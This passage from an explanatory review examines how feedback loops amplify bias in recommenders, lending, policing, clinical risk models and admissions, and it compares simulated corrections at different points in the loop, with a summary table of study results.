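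Another of their simulations adds random content to a recommender that otherwise pushes people's interests toward 0 or 1. If 20% of recommendations are random, with an average of 0.5, the average recommendation is 0.9 for an interested user and 0.1 for an uninterested one. Their interests would settle near those values unless random content moved them across the midpoint. The two groups' average interests started only 0.2 apart, so the gap can still grow much wider even with a fairly large share of random content. Adding more random content narrows the gap further but reduces engagement.

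### Ranking design choices by simulation

She and colleagues built FairSense to compare designs before anyone puts them into use. A developer supplies the design options, a measure of unfairness and a model of how the surroundings respond. Where the developer is unsure, such as about how much a default lowers a credit score, the tool tries a range of values. It simulates each combination of settings repeatedly until the average result is stable. If F(t) is the unfairness at step t, the main score for a run is

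largest increase = (highest F(t) in the run) − F(1)

A regression then estimates how much of the variation in this score each setting explains.

In the lending study, which covered 768 combinations, the choice between maximising profit and satisfying equal opportunity explained 76.5% of the variation. The bank's relative cost of a default explained 8.7%, and the change in credit score after a default explained 1.4%. The approval gap increased less when the lender maximised profit. Liu and colleagues offer some theoretical support by proving that maximising profit cannot lower a group's average score over one round if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

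This result is weaker than it sounds, because a setting can explain most of the variation even when there is little variation to explain. Here, the difference in the largest increase was only about 2.5 percentage points. The score also ignores the starting gap, so a lender whose approval gap stays at 30 points scores 0, while one whose gap grows from 5 points to 12 scores 7. The study is therefore evidence about which lender's gap grows more, not about which lender is fairer.

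The second case study simulated a model that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. Patients whose doctors prescribe too little may visit more hospitals, which raises their scores. The choice between two types of model explained 97% of the variation in how much the gap between men's and women's scores grew. In the third case study, on policing, the share of crimes outside predicted hot spots that police discovered explained 69% of the variation, and the share they discovered inside explained 5%. Police coverage became less uneven when they discovered more of the crimes outside the hot spots. She et al. suggest sending some officers to other areas, which is consistent with the analysis by Ensign et al.

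The policing study didn't compare corrections directly, because the prediction model and the number of hot spots stayed the same. The rankings also depend on the ranges the researchers chose. The discovery rate varied from 20 to 50% outside hot spots but only from 80 to 100% inside them, which accounts for part of the difference in importance. Nobody has checked the simulations against a deployed system. Running a sample of 33 lending combinations took six minutes and gave a similar ranking to running all 768, which took more than two hours.

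### Experiments that repeat retraining

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared corrections at several points in the same loop. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from the 1990s to predict which intensive care patients would die within 48 hours, then updated it with each new year's data. They simulated a worst case in which doctors gave palliative care to every patient the model flagged, and those it had flagged by mistake died. The records then made these mistakes look correct, and the next version of the model learned from those records.

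- **Decision rule:** A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of survivors led to better long-run accuracy than one that flagged 19%.
- **Model:** When the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, simple models deteriorated much less than complex ones. Limiting how closely a complex model could fit its data also helped.
- **Update schedule:** In a test on income data, frequent updates did more harm than occasional ones only when the model discarded its older records.
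- **Update data:** Leaving every flagged patient out of the new training data worked better than reweighting the records, adjusting for the expected error rate or removing only the least certain cases.

Leaving out flagged patients works without identifying which records are false. This is a large advantage because, in a test on credit data, no detection method found the false records better than chance. An earlier study, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, likewise found that refitting a model on all its data was safer than updating it continuously.

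Adam and colleagues measured accuracy, not differences between patient groups, but the loop could easily produce them. Suppose 90% of patients in each of two groups would have survived, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of survivors in one group and 19% in the other. The first update would then wrongly count about 8% of the first group and 17% of the second as deaths.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, simulated a film recommender for 40,000 rounds, retraining it every 50. They measured whether popular films reached a larger share of the people who would like them than obscure films did. To cut the feedback loop, they trained the model only on clicks from random recommendations. The bias still grew, though more slowly, because the model favoured films with more clicks even when those clicks came from random recommendations.

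Two corrections to the ranking each divided a film's predicted score by its number of clicks raised to a power α. With α = 0.5, the score of a film with 100 clicks is divided by 10, and that of a film with 4 clicks by 2. When α stayed fixed, the bias kept growing. When α increased over time, the bias rose at first and then fell below the level under the fixed correction, so a short test would have favoured the fixed version.

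A third correction lowered a film's score when a user ignored it. Suppose the model gives a user a 50% chance of liking a film, and users look at the third place in the list half the time. If the film appears there and the user doesn't click, the estimate falls to 33%, then to 11% if it happens again. The correction reduced the bias without hurting performance, since the total number of clicks increased.

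Corrections to the model and to the update can also be nearly interchangeable. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) calculates how much the average popularity of items in the training data rises in one round:

increase = K·θ/(D + K)

D is the number of existing records, K is the number of new records from recommendations, and θ is how much more popular the recommended items are on average than those in the existing data. With D = 100,000, K = 10,000 and θ = 5, adding the new records raises the average popularity of items in the data by 0.45. Halving θ by correcting the model reduces this increase to 0.23, and halving K by admitting fewer new records reduces it to 0.24.

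Applying a fairness rule in every round doesn't always help. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a college that retrains its admissions model partly on the model's own labels. Suppose the data contain two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four more applicants prepare to meet the college's criteria, and the model labels all four as qualified, although only three are. Human reviewers then add one qualified and one unqualified applicant. The share labelled as qualified rises from 50% to 70%, so the next model is more likely to accept applicants.

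Under Xie and Zhang's assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round, and it eventually reaches 100% if people supply too few of the labels. The share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall at the same time. They find that common fairness rules may not benefit the disadvantaged group in the long run, even when the college enforces them in every round. They propose changing the retraining process instead.

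### What studies of recommender loops have tested

In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) looked for corrections that researchers had tested with repeated model updates. They screened 347 papers and kept 24, of which 22 were about recommenders. Seventeen of the 24 corrected the model or its training, two corrected the data, three corrected the outputs, and two added a new component to the system. These counts show how often researchers have studied each kind of correction, but not how well each one works.

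Thirteen of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as clicks, and four measured only fairness. Seven measured both, including FairSense, which is not a recommender. Ten studies included tests on live users, but seven of those measured only performance. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested corrections without updating the model. They also cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but later failed.

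### Results from different parts of the loop

The table lists comparisons from this and earlier sections. These comparisons use different measures and starting points, so their effect sizes cannot be used to rank the parts of the loop.

| Intervention point | Comparison | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pham and colleagues: examine the parts of an image that affect braking, or the whole image at a moderate resolution | Recovered 24–45% of relevant missed pedestrians and cyclists, against 0–21% | Laboratory, street images |
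| Data | Blattner and Nelson: make credit scores equally precise, or train a separate model for each group | Equal precision would roughly halve the approval gap; separate models barely improved the scores | Simulation from real records |
| Data | Zhu and colleagues: train on clicks from random recommendations, or on all clicks | Bias grew more slowly but did not stop | Simulation |
| Model | Wu, Jiang and colleagues: add a calibrated predictor and a judge, or use two agents alone | Planted bias was 74% lower with one biased agent and 30% lower with all agents biased | Laboratory, language models, one round |
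| Decision rule | She and colleagues: maximise profit, or satisfy equal opportunity | The approval gap's largest increase was about 2.5 points smaller with profit maximisation | Simulation |
| Decision rule | Zhu and colleagues: strengthen a score correction over time, or keep it fixed | Bias eventually fell with the strengthening correction but kept growing with the fixed one | Simulation |
| Decision rule | Taori and Hashimoto: sample a sentence, or search for the likeliest | Quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion, against 2.5 to 5.7 | Laboratory, language model |
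| Decision rule | Brantingham and colleagues: let an algorithm or an analyst choose where to patrol | Ethnic shares of arrests were similar | Field |
| Objective | Wu, Liu and colleagues: pay a variety bonus, or appeal to fairness | The bonus made hiring much more even | Laboratory, language models |
| Objective | Hashimoto and colleagues: minimise the worst losses, or the average loss | 85% of users of African-American English said they would stay, against 70% | Laboratory, online workers |
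| Objective | Palit and colleagues: penalise unequal wealth, or unequal opportunity | The final wealth gap was 47, against 1,087 | Simulation |
| Objective | Hu and Zhang: train for long-term fairness, or with no fairness rule | The gap in round 4 was 0.003, against 0.433, with accuracy of 69% against 82% | Simulation |
| Objective and data | Valdrighi and colleagues: pursue fairness with or without estimated outcomes for refused applicants | The lending gap was 0.03, against 0.30 | Simulation |
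| Update | Ensign and colleagues: discard some police discoveries, or keep them all | Predictions fluctuated around the correct rates instead of varying widely | Simulation |
| Update | Wyllie and colleagues: fill equal quotas for each group and label, or don't | Gaps narrowed in three of four datasets | Simulation |
| Update | Adam and colleagues: leave flagged patients out, or use other filters and weights | Leaving them out preserved the most accuracy | Simulation |
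| Update | Xiong and colleagues: save only cases that match the correct answer, or save all | 38.9% of health record tasks were correct, against 13.0% | Laboratory, language model |

The only field experiment here compared two ways of directing patrols, and neither was a correction for bias.

### Correcting the loop or the initial data

Many researchers argue for correcting the update or the objective rather than the initial data, because a loop can recreate a bias after someone removes it. The arithmetic supports this when each round adds new disparity and the loop gain is high. The experiments on patients and films also favour corrections that keep working as the model changes. But none of the studies in the table compares a one-time data correction with a repeated correction to the update over many rounds.

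A one-time correction can last if the loop adds no new disparity. In the urn model of policing, for example, correcting the historical records once would keep the expected split of patrols at 50/50 if the two areas had equal crime rates, but not if the rates differed.

A single correction can also move a system past a tipping point, an effect that a recurrence with a constant loop gain cannot represent. In the invented loan market, if the lender charged group B the same price as group A for one round, it would see a 10% default rate and could then keep the lower price. The temporary training subsidy in the example based on Coate and Loury's model works similarly.

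A corrected objective can fail if the data lack the outcomes it depends on. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, the fairness objective had little effect until the agent estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid. Some fairness objectives can also prevent retraining from converging, although Jin and colleagues propose others that keep it stable.

Perception errors are the clearest case for correcting an early stage. Suppose a planner receives only Faster R-CNN's detections from one image, and the detector misses 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. The planner cannot distinguish a missed child from an empty road, so no objective or decision rule can make it brake for one and not the other. If it brakes for everyone detected, it brakes for 94.8% of adults and 73.9% of children. To equalize those rates without braking on empty roads, it would have to ignore about 22%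 of detected adults, which would make adults less safe without helping any children.

Later video frames or a second sensor could help detect some of the missed children, but only by giving the planner new information. The planner could also slow the vehicle near schools, which would make a missed detection less dangerous without correcting it.

Thin credit records and the unreported crimes in Bogotá pose a similar problem, because in both cases the data lack information that neither a separate model for each group nor cutting the feedback loop can supply.

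An operator could try to find out which kind of loop it has before choosing a correction. If the recurrence holds, each change in the gap is g times the previous change. If a lender's gap goes from 5 points to 5.5 and then 5.95, the changes are 0.5 and 0.45, so g is 0.9 and b is 1. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to estimate g and b this way. If a lender approves about 60% of applicants and has 10,000 in each group per round, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 0.7 points, which is more than either change. The lender would need many rounds of data, or an experiment that changes one part of the loop.
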